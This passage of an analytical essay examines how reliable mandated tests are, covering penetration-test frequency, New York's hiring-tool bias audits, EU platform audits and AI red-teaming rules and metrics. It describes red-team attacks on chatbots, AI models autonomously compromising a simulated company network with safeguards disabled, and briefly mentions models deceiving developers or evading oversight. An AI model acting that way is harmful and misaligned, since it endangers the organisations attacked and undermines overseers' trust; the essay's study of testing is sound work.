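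How often a company should test depends on how good the test is. Suppose that security holes appear at random times, only the test reveals them, the company fixes them at once, and each test has the same independent chance of catching any given hole. A perfect yearly test then leaves a hole open for six months on average. A yearly test that catches half of the holes leaves a hole open for 18 months. A monthly test that catches only 20% leaves a hole open for four and a half months, a shorter time than with the perfect yearly test.

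Successive tests are probably not independent, since a team that overlooks a hole in January may overlook it in February for the same reason. Even so, a regulator that doesn't know what share of holes a test catches has little basis for preferring a thorough yearly test to a crude frequent one.

### What researchers have found

The most direct evidence comes from studies in which several people or techniques tested the same software. Austin and Williams (2011), in *One Technique Is Not Enough*, searched two electronic health record systems for vulnerabilities using planned manual attacks, less structured manual attacks, an automated attack tool and automated code analysis. No technique found every type of vulnerability, and almost no individual vulnerability was found by more than one technique. The planned manual attacks found the most design flaws, code analysis found the most programming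 errors, and the automated attack tool found the most vulnerabilities per hour.

In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, Finifter and Wagner (2011) compared nine versions of the same web application, which different teams had built for a programming contest. Reading the code revealed more vulnerabilities than attacking the application from outside with a tool, but the attacks found some that the reader had missed, and the overlap was again small. When two searches of one program find mostly different faults, there are probably others that neither found, though the results differ partly because each method is suited to different kinds of fault.

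Differences between people can be just as large. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not reliably better. The developers read code rather than attacking a running system, so the study is only indirect evidence about penetration testers. It fits Anderson's complaint that the result depends on the team, but it also suggests that a client may not be able to pick a good team by its experience.

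All three studies are more than ten years old and used small pieces of software. They suggest that a single test misses a lot, but none gives a catch rate that a regulator could apply to a bank's whole network.

The Bank of England has evidence from real banks through its CBEST scheme, which has tested important British financial firms since 2014. The tests are much like DORA's, which follow a European framework that drew on such national schemes. The Bank's published summaries describe familiar weaknesses, including unpatched or badly configured systems, poorly protected passwords, excessive access rights and staff who fall for tricks. The results are informative because skilled attackers still find such basic problems in large, closely supervised firms.

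It is harder to say whether the tests have made the firms safer. Similar findings recur, but the Bank does not test the same firms every year, so the repetition doesn't show that any one firm failed to fix its problems. The summaries also do not compare test results with the incidents that firms later suffered. The Bank presumably knows about many of those incidents, so it is better placed than most to make the comparison.

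Insurers do have records of later incidents. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed 18 studies, 11 of them from industry, that linked security measures to outcomes such as infections or insurance claims. The best predictor was the attack surface, roughly how much of an organisation's systems an attacker can reach, followed by how quickly the organisation installed security patches. In data from the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that hardened their systems, for instance by switching off unneeded services, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. The insurer Coalition found that customers running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely to make a claim.

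The review reports no results for penetration testing, but this is not evidence that it fails. Woods and Seymour warn against reading much into such gaps, because researchers mostly studied what they could observe by scanning a company from outside, and a scan cannot show whether the company commissioned a penetration test.

The review offers support both for and against requiring a yearly test. Testers look for exposed services and missing patches, so a company that acts on their report should improve on the two things that best predict incidents. But Marsh found fewer claims among companies that patched serious flaws within seven days, and a yearly test does little to maintain that pace. A scan would also find many of the same problems for less money. Woods and Seymour conclude that how well a company implements a measure matters more than whether the measure is in place, and that mandates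 for specific measures are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. Their evidence for this is mostly correlational, but the conclusion seems especially relevant to penetration testing, because a company can meet the requirement with either a thorough test or a superficial one.

Even a correlation between testing and fewer breaches would be weak evidence that testing prevents them. In one study in the review, 69% of companies that required a second proof of identity at login paid a ransom after an attack, compared with 81% of those that didn't. A login check doesn't help restore lost files, so the likely explanation is that well-run companies are more likely both to require one and to avoid paying. Well-run companies probably also buy better penetration tests. Some editions of IBM's yearly survey have associated red-team testing with lower breach costs, but every company surveyed had suffered a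 breach, so the survey can't show whether testing prevents them.

No published study appears to show that legally requiring penetration tests reduces breaches. Such tests have been compulsory for more than twenty years, so this lack of evidence counts against the hope that requiring a test will produce evidence of whether it works. Researchers could match driving test records with accidents, but penetration test reports mostly stay with the company that paid for them. Karger and Schell had already complained in 1974 that managers of penetrated systems were very reluctant to release the details.

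A better study looks possible. The Federal Trade Commission's rule exempts firms that hold information on fewer than 5,000 consumers from the testing duty, and since May 2024 firms have had to report breaches that affect at least 500 consumers. A researcher could compare the breach reports of firms just above and just below the 5,000 line. The exemption also lifts some other duties, such as having a written incident response plan, so any difference would reflect the combined effect of all these duties. But if there were no difference, it would be hard to argue that testing helped firms of that size much.

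### A yearly test when attackers change within the year

AI systems that can break into networks on their own weaken the case for a 12-month interval between tests. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April.

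A company that passed a penetration test in April would still have a current result in December, even though the abilities of automated attackers had changed a great deal in between. None of the rules in the table clearly makes such a change a reason to test again. The card standard requires a new test when the company's own systems change significantly, but not when attackers improve.

The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways. The network had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards meant to stop customers from using the models this way. A real company would also have to pay people to set the scope, watch for damage and fix what the agent found.

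But the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168. If the interval was set at a year because skilled labour is expensive, that reason is disappearing, and even fairly small firms could afford the monthly test in the calculation above. Researchers could also plant known faults in a copy of a network and run an agent on it a hundred times for roughly $17,000. That would measure both the agent's catch rate and its reliability, which has always been expensive to do with human teams. All hundred runs might miss the same fault, so the researchers would want to try several models and some human testers too.

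## Audits of algorithms: New York's hiring law and the EU's platform rules

An auditor under New York City's hiring law has much less freedom than a penetration tester, who chooses how to attack, because the city prescribes the audit's calculation. But the calculation has its own flaws, and the law leaves employers to decide whether their tools need an audit.

### Who needs an audit

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. The law required a bias audit but left the details to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which in effect had to design the test. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the council that the bias audit had been "a novel and, at the time, undefined concept". Mayuga said that DCWP was not expert in AI or discrimination and that the administration at the time gave it no new resources to develop that expertise.

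The agency's rule took effect in July 2023, after two rounds of public comment and two postponements. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a hiring tool needs an audit only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. An employer that gives a tool's score 60% of the weight in deciding whom to interview therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same tool but gives its score 40% and an interviewer's opinion 60% doesn't, and an outsider can't see these weights.

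The audit must be less than a year old, and the employer must notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The auditor may not work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The first draft of the rules, DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), excluded only people involved in using or developing the tool, and in its worked example the vendor did the audit.

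### The calculation for tools that select people

For tools that select which applicants move forward, for instance to an interview, the auditor calculates impact ratios from the share of each group's applicants that the tool selected. In an example in the final rule, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.98. The auditor repeats this for seven racial and ethnic categories and for the 14 combinations of those categories with sex.

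The combinations can reveal a disadvantage that the broader categories hide, but they also produce very small groups. In the same example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. Selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

To avoid such noise, the rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically reasonable, but it means that some groups learn almost nothing from the audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined published audits and found that employers had left out a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups.

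The rule's example also contains a mistake. One table shows the tool selecting 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, but the figures in the table of combinations add up to 172 of 395. The ratio for Hispanic applicants is 0.97 using the first figures and about 0.84 using the second. The mistake has no legal effect, but the agency missed it when reviewing a document meant to show auditors how to calculate the ratio.

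Even a correct ratio only compares outcomes. It doesn't show whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that selected applicants at random would get ratios close to 1 in a large sample, even though it ignored their ability. A low ratio doesn't prove that a tool is unfair either, because the groups may differ in something the job really requires. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, distinguish equal outcomes from equal accuracy across groups. They note that measuring accuracy requires knowing which candidates were suitable, which the data for a bias audit don't show.

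The audit also does not compare the tool with what the employer would do without it. In a public comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, a supporter of automated assessment argues that a recruiter glancing at a CV for ten seconds is more biased than most software and leaves no record to audit. The commenter offers no data. But an applicant who reads that a tool has a ratio of 0.75 would need the equivalent figure for the human recruiters to know whether to avoid the tool, and no law requires the employer to publish that figure.

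### The median rule

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to decide how high a score is good enough. The agency's first draft compared the average scores of different groups. If one group averaged 40 and the highest-scoring group averaged 50, the ratio was 0.8. But a ratio of averages depends on where the scale starts. If a vendor added 100 points to everyone's score, no one's rank would change, but the ratio would rise to 140/150, or 0.93.

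The agency dropped this method in its second draft, and the final rule uses a "scoring rate" instead, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In the rule's example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3% of the men and 44.7% of the women score above the median, so the ratio for women is 0.82. Adding the same number of points to everyone's score no longer changes this ratio.

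But the median is only one possible cut-off, and employers with many applicants usually want far fewer than half of them. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply and the employer interviews the top 20.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio for group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Above the median score | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Among the top 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |

The employer can publish a perfect ratio while selecting people from group A at four times the rate of group B.

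Filippi and colleagues, who work at the audit firm Holistic AI, describe two groups whose scores follow bell curves centred on 50 but with different spreads. Both of the city's methods give a ratio of exactly 1, however much the spreads differ. If the standard deviations are 6 and 14, an employer that takes the top fifth of all applicants will select about 11% of the first group and 30% of the second, a ratio of about 0.36. An employer that rejects only the bottom fifth will favour the first group instead. Which group the tool disadvantages therefore depends on the employer's cut-off, which the city's methods don't take into account.

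They also tested the median rule on real data from a recruitment company that had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and passed those above 50. Checking each model separately for sex and ethnicity gave 20 cases. In three, at least one group fell below 0.8 at the company's real cut-off but not at the median. Three misses in 20 is not a severe failure rate, and one company's models can't show how common the problem is. But 50 was near the middle of the scale, where the median rule should do better than at more extreme cut-offs.

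Filippi and colleagues propose two alternatives. One averages the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, and the other reports the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Both would catch the bell-curve example, but they give weight to cut-offs that no employer would use, unless the auditor has some idea of how many people the employer will reject. The simplest fix would be to calculate the ratio at the employer's actual cut-off. That is hard under the present rule because auditors can pool data from several employers, whose cut-offs may differ.

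Holistic AI warned the agency in a January 2023 comment that the new metric could be misleading when scores cluster at two separate levels. The agency adopted the median rule in April anyway. Holistic AI sells audits and might benefit from more complicated ones, but anyone can check its argument with a table like the one above.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students at Cornell University to search employers' websites as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. Across 391 employers, the team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, with only 11 employers publishing both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted a report.

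An employer whose report the students didn't find may be breaking the law. It may also use no such tool, have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or have put the report somewhere the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others should have. When Consumer Reports emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One said that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

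Nearly all of the 386 published ratios in the study were above 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. The students' sample also excludes an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began.

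An employer has a fairly clear motive for doing this. A bad audit result doesn't break the law, but the employer must publish it, and a rejected applicant could use it as evidence in a discrimination suit. Wright and colleagues calculate that a year of the maximum daily fine comes to $547,500 per violation, and a large discrimination case can cost much more.

Selective publication can make audit results look much better than they are. If half of 100 audits are unfavourable, and employers publish all the favourable ones but only a tenth of the rest, the public sees 55 reports, of which 91% are favourable. Nobody knows the real proportions in New York. A reader who sees mostly good results can't tell whether the tools are fair or the bad reports went unpublished, and neither can a legislature that relies on publication to put pressure on employers.

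### Missing people and invented applicants

In a later, larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had one. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for stronger rules, but the team published its data and code.

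At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, though none of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone. The 53% figure is consistent with the earlier finding that nearly all ratios were above 0.8, because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios. If each of 20 had an independent 3% chance of falling below 0.8, 46% of audits would have at least one that did. Some of the low ratios will reflect real disadvantages and others will be due to chance in small groups, but the law gives readers no way to tell which are which.

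Auditors also calculated the ratios differently. Under the rule, no ratio can exceed 1, because the highest rate is always the divisor, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. In most of these cases, the auditors had different interpretations of which groups could serve as the comparison. The results are therefore not fully reliable, even with a fixed formula.

The most common problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The auditor must report how many applicants have missing data but leaves them out of the ratios.

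Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much missing race data could change the reported ratio. Suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 applicants known to belong to a group, the most selected group had a selection rate of 0.5, and 50 more applicants are of unknown race. The reported ratio, which excludes those 50, is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. If all 50 belonged to this group and the tool rejected them all, the true rate would be 40 out of 150 and the ratio would be 0.53. If the tool selected all 50, the rate would be 90 out of 150 and the ratio would be 1.2, so this group would be the most selected.

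They found that 70% of the ratios they could test this way might be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Employers could narrow the range because they know whether the tool selected an applicant, even when they don't know the applicant's race. Suppose it selected 20 of the 50 unknown applicants. In the worst case, the group includes all 30 who were rejected and none of the 20 who were selected. In the best case, it includes all 20 who were selected and none of the 30 who were rejected. If the top rate stays at 0.5, the ratio is between 0.62 and 1.0 instead of between 0.53 and 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that laws require auditors to report results for the unknown applicants,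 which would take almost no extra work.

Some audits didn't involve real applicants. The rule allows "test data" when an employer has too little data from actual use, and 16% of the reports relied on it. The auditor must describe how it obtained the test data, but the rule sets no standard for the data. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so in a large sample the ratios will be near 1 whatever the tool does.

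Three quarters of the reports used historical data, but it was often pooled from several employers. An employer that has never used a tool can rely entirely on other employers' results, while one that has used it must contribute its own data, though the rule sets no minimum. The researchers found employers whose reports contained identical results, apparently because they came from the same analysis. The rule permits this, and pooling helps with small samples, but an applicant who reads an employer's audit often can't tell whether any of it describes that employer.

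The law sets no pass mark, so some auditors set their own. One gave a "pass" even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone. A vendor announced that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", a claim that the audit's calculation could not support.

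### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how DCWP, the city agency responsible for the law, had enforced it in its first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential instances.

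These are potential violations, and the city might be able to explain some of them. But one reviewer found 17 times as many problems as another in the same documents, so the review is not a reliable test either. The Comptroller's office blamed the agency's failure to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, adds that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits itself.

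The agency had picked the 32 companies from Cornell and ACLU lists of employers that had published audits. An employer that used a tool but published nothing was therefore at no risk of being inspected in this round.

The agency otherwise waited for complaints, and it received very few. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know about, and those who tried may not have got through. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the agency. The operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

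The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to commit to fully investigating the 17 potential violations. I think the agency should have found out why complaints were rare before using their low number as part of its case that employers were complying.

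New York got a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, in January 2026, and DCWP got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* describes the first priorities as hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November the agency had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early concerns and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

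New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits and better paperwork, but it won't make the median a better cut-off.

Other states have been cautious about copying New York's audit requirement. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a Connecticut law that draws on New York's and takes effect in October 2027. It requires employers to tell people what a tool is for and what data it uses, but not to conduct a bias audit. A court hearing a discrimination claim may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias. Illinois has banned the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment, also without requiring an audit. In both states, an employer can still present a test in its defence, and the other side can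 then dispute what the test measured, but New York's law does not require anyone to address that question.

### Reasonable assurance under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a very different kind of yearly audit for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. The European Commission decides which services qualify. Companies have challenged some of these decisions in court, but they can't quietly conclude that the law doesn't apply to them, so null compliance is much less of a problem.

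The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the act. Some are specific, like keeping a public archive of advertisements or explaining the main criteria that a recommendation algorithm uses. Others are very broad. A platform must assess the "systemic risks" that its service creates, for instance to elections, children or fundamental rights, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. The auditor has a legal right to access the relevant data and premises, which New York's rule does not give auditors.

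The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and then gives an overall opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unlike a New York employer, a platform that receives either of the last two must respond, and it has a month to set out what it will change or justify not following the auditor's recommendations.

The Commission's detailed rules, adopted in October 2023, require auditors to reach their conclusions with "reasonable assurance", a term financial auditors use for a high but not absolute level of confidence. They commonly treat the remaining risk as the product of three probabilities: that something would go wrong without controls, that the company's own controls would miss it, and that the auditor would miss it too. If these are 40%, 50% and 25%, there is a 5% chance that a breach exists and nobody has caught it.

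The 25% is the share of problems the auditor misses. Financial auditors can roughly estimate it from many decades of frauds and corrected accounts that eventually came to light. An auditor who examines whether a video platform has done enough to protect teenagers has very little comparable experience. "Reasonable assurance" in that case is a professional judgement about how much work is enough, and no study has measured how often such judgements are right.

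Most of the early auditors were large accounting and consulting firms. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Holistic AI, whose researchers had criticised New York's median rule, audited Wikipedia. The platform chooses and pays its auditor, but the auditor may not advise the platform on the audited matters in the year before or after the audit, accept a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

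The first reports came out in late 2024, and several of the overall opinions were negative. But a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative, so a platform that fails one minor duty gets the same overall result as one that fails many serious ones. Readers have to go through long reports duty by duty to tell them apart. Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, presumably the ones readers most wanted to know about.

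Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021), while the act was still a proposal, that auditors could lose their independence to the small number of very large companies that hire them. The act also imposes broad duties without saying how much risk is acceptable or how to measure whether a safeguard works, so auditors have partly relied on benchmarks that the platforms supplied. Power would expect auditors to check that a company carried out a risk assessment rather than whether the assessment was right.

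New York's audit uses a precise formula that often measures the wrong thing. The EU's audits cover roughly the right things, but there is no settled way to measure them. They are easier to check, though, because the Commission investigates some of the same duties itself. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. Researchers can compare the Commission's findings on each point with the conclusions in X's audit reports, and do the same whenever the Commission finishes another case. Because the Commission chooses which platforms to investigate, these comparisons won't show what share of breaches auditors catch across all platforms, but they would show how often auditors missed the breaches the Commission found.

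## Red teaming of AI models

People who red-team an AI model try to make it misbehave by whatever means they can think of. Unlike New York's auditors, they usually have no formula to follow, and unlike the EU's platform auditors, they usually have no list of legal duties. The meaning of "red teaming" has also changed over the years.

### From war games to chatbots

In US military exercises during the Cold War, a red team played the Soviet side so that commanders could see how their plans held up against someone trying to defeat them. Computer security specialists borrowed the term for people who attack an organisation as a real intruder would, often without warning the staff who defend it. Tiger teams had done similar work in the early 1970s. Military and security red teams both imitated a particular kind of enemy, and they tested the defenders as well as the equipment.

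In 2022 AI developers began using the term "red teaming" more loosely. For *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had one language model write questions for another and found tens of thousands of offensive replies. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid 324 people to provoke the company's models and published nearly 39,000 of their attempts. Neither team imitated a particular enemy or tested how a defender would respond. *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, by the economists Rehse, Valet and Walter, points out that Anthropic's testers rated their own success.

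In August 2023 more than 2,000 people took turns attacking chatbots from eight companies at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Some tasks resembled penetration testing, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. But participants could also score points for getting a model to make factual errors, and one persuaded a model that 9 plus 10 is 21. The event showed that amateurs could find faults quickly, but it couldn't show what share of the faults they missed, because nobody knew how many the models had. Even so, an industry comment in The CyberWire's *Red Teaming and Standards Development in President Biden's AI Executive Order* claims that the event "proved the value of these kinds of engagements".

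### The US order of 2023

Two months later, the term entered federal policy when President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defined AI red teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". The order added that dedicated teams using adversarial methods do most of this work, and its examples of flaws include discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* notes that this definition is broader than the usual security meaning and doesn't necessarily involve an attack. A company could apparently have met it by systematically asking a system ordinary questions to look for flaws.

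The order gave NIST, the US measurement agency, 270 days to write guidelines for red-team tests. But it gave the Commerce Department only 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing the most powerful models. Until the guidelines existed, these companies had to report the results of any red teaming they had done on a few dangers, including biological weapons, hacking and self-replication. Read literally, this did not require them to do any red teaming.

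This was a fairly sensible way to start, because officials could learn what companies were already doing before deciding what to require. But they had little time to learn from it, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (The White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

Trump later issued an order with a voluntary process. According to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*, it provides for government testing of models within 30 days of their public release, down from 90 days in an earlier version. Trump had scrapped that version, saying it "could have been a blocker" to innovation, CIO Dive reports.

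### Article 55 and the state laws

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required companies to conduct adversarial testing since August 2025. The testing is meant to help with "identifying and mitigating systemic risks", a purpose that suits red teaming well. But the article doesn't define adversarial testing or set a minimum amount of it, and companies can use their own staff as testers.

In April 2024, Rehse and colleagues noted that legislators had left the details to codes of practice and standards that did not exist yet. A voluntary code has since supplied some of the details, but the standards are still missing. Companies can't just borrow a method from public benchmarks either. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities that matter under the act. About 62% of the relevant coverage concerned a model's tendency to make things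 up, and none concerned evading human oversight or self-replication. Companies have private tests for these, and newer benchmarks may have appeared, but outsiders would struggle to say what the state of the art is.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the state's law on the most advanced AI models, doesn't mention red teaming or adversarial testing in its duties for developers. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework describing how they approach catastrophic risks, including how they decide that a model's capabilities have become dangerous. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

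The state sets no test method and no pass mark. A company must follow its own framework and may not make materially false statements about it, so the strictness of the law depends heavily on what each company chooses to promise. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the promises vague. A stricter 2024 bill, Senate Bill 1047, would have required third-party audits of developers' safeguards, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the governor vetoed it.

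Senate Bill 53 could still produce some evidence about the tests. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the largest ones must also regularly send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Officials could compare these summaries with later incidents, much as researchers compared driving tests with accidents. Outsiders can't, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the yearly public summary will be anonymous. There may also be very few incidents to study, because most of the definition covers only death, injury or catastrophic damage, though it also includes a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

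New York's legislature initially went further. The bill it passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), required large developers to describe their testing procedure in detail and keep records that would let third parties "replicate the testing procedure". This clause addressed the reliability of the tests, which the other American texts did not cover. However, developers did not have to give the records to researchers.

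Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the whole text with one close to California's, effective from January 2027.

The new version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is less specific about testing than the old one. It omits the clause on replication and the ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the law no longer includes an earlier requirement for third-party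 audits. The state's financial regulator can write further rules, so New York could still specify a testing method without another legislative vote.

| Text | Must a developer run adversarial tests? | Who chooses the method? | Who sets the pass mark? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | No, but it had to report results | NIST was to write guidelines | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | The developer, with help from a voluntary code | Nobody |
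| California's Senate Bill 53 | No, it must follow its own framework | The developer | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | No, it must follow its own framework | The developer | The developer |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | It must test with questions about listed risks | The standard, but the company can write the questions | The standard: 90% |

### China's question banks

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but it supports the government's registration of public AI services that can influence opinion, so a company that ignores it takes a risk.

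Under the main text, at least 90% of a model's sampled output must contain none of 31 kinds of risky content. These range from incitement to overthrow the socialist system to breaches of someone's privacy. An appendix "for reference" describes the test. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly. People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank, and automated tools check its answers to at least 1,000 questions. The model must reach 90% on both checks.

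The appendix also sets limits on refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of legitimate questions on subjects such as Chinese history and religious belief. Testers check each limit with at least 300 questions. The 5% limit is a good feature of the standard because without it, a company could pass the content test with a model that refused everything.

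The sample is large enough to measure the pass rate to within about two percentage points. If 900 of 1,000 answers are acceptable, the standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000, or about 0.95 percentage points. The 95% margin is roughly twice that, so the true rate is probably between 88% and 92%. A model with a true rate of 88% would pass a single check about 3% of the time, while one with a true rate of 92% would pass about 99% of the time.

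Luck matters more for models close to the threshold. A model with a true rate of 89% would pass about one check in six. The test method doesn't limit how often a company may draw a new sample, and with five independent tries this model would have about a 60% chance of passing at least once.

But this "true rate" applies only to the question bank, which the company can write itself. The standard sets the topics and the number of questions, but it doesn't supply the questions or specify their difficulty. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) notes that neither Article 55 nor the Chinese standard requires any particular academic benchmark. Two companies can therefore both report 92% after tests of very different difficulty.

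Companies can also train their models for the test. The standard suggests that they use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. It gives the bank used in the final check a different name, but the test method doesn't require the two banks to contain different questions. A model trained on the exact questions may do well without having become safer in general.

The single pass mark can also hide a complete failure on one kind of risk. For 14 of the 31 kinds, including content that endangers someone's physical or mental health, the bank needs only 20 questions each, or 1% of a 2,000-question bank. A model could fail every question on nine of these risks, answer all the others acceptably, and score 91%. Every question counts equally, so a breach of business ethics has the same weight as dangerous medical advice.

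A perfect score on 1,000 questions would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%, and the pass mark allows 10%. A service that answers a million similar questions a day could pass while producing up to 100,000 risky answers a day. Most real questions are much less provocative than the test's, so the actual number should be far lower, but the test results can't be used to estimate how much lower.

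### What an attack success rate depends on

Outside China, companies and researchers often summarise red teaming with an attack success rate, which depends on someone judging whether the model produced the unwanted behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, show that the rate is usually the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attempts that succeeded. A goal is something the attacker wants from the model, such as instructions for making a phishing website. A tester may make dozens of attempts at a goal and count it as achieved if one succeeds.

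The number of attempts testers make per goal can greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose testers achieve 5% of their goals with one attempt at each. If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^50. The share of goals achieved within 50 attempts therefore depends on how *p* varies across the goals, as well as on its 5% average.

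| How the failures are spread | One attempt per goal | Best of 50 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every goal has a 5% chance of success | 5% | 92% |
| Half the goals have a 10% chance, the rest none | 5% | 50% |
| One goal in 20 always succeeds, the rest never do | 5% | 5% |

A reader who sees only the 5% can't tell which of these models the company has tested. A regulator also can't compare the 5% with a rival's 50% without knowing how many attempts the rival's testers made.

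Published research has made the mistake of comparing attacks that were given different numbers of attempts. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, the researchers reported an 89% success rate for their own attack and 31% for an older one. But they collected 392 answers per goal with their own attack and only one with the older attack. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

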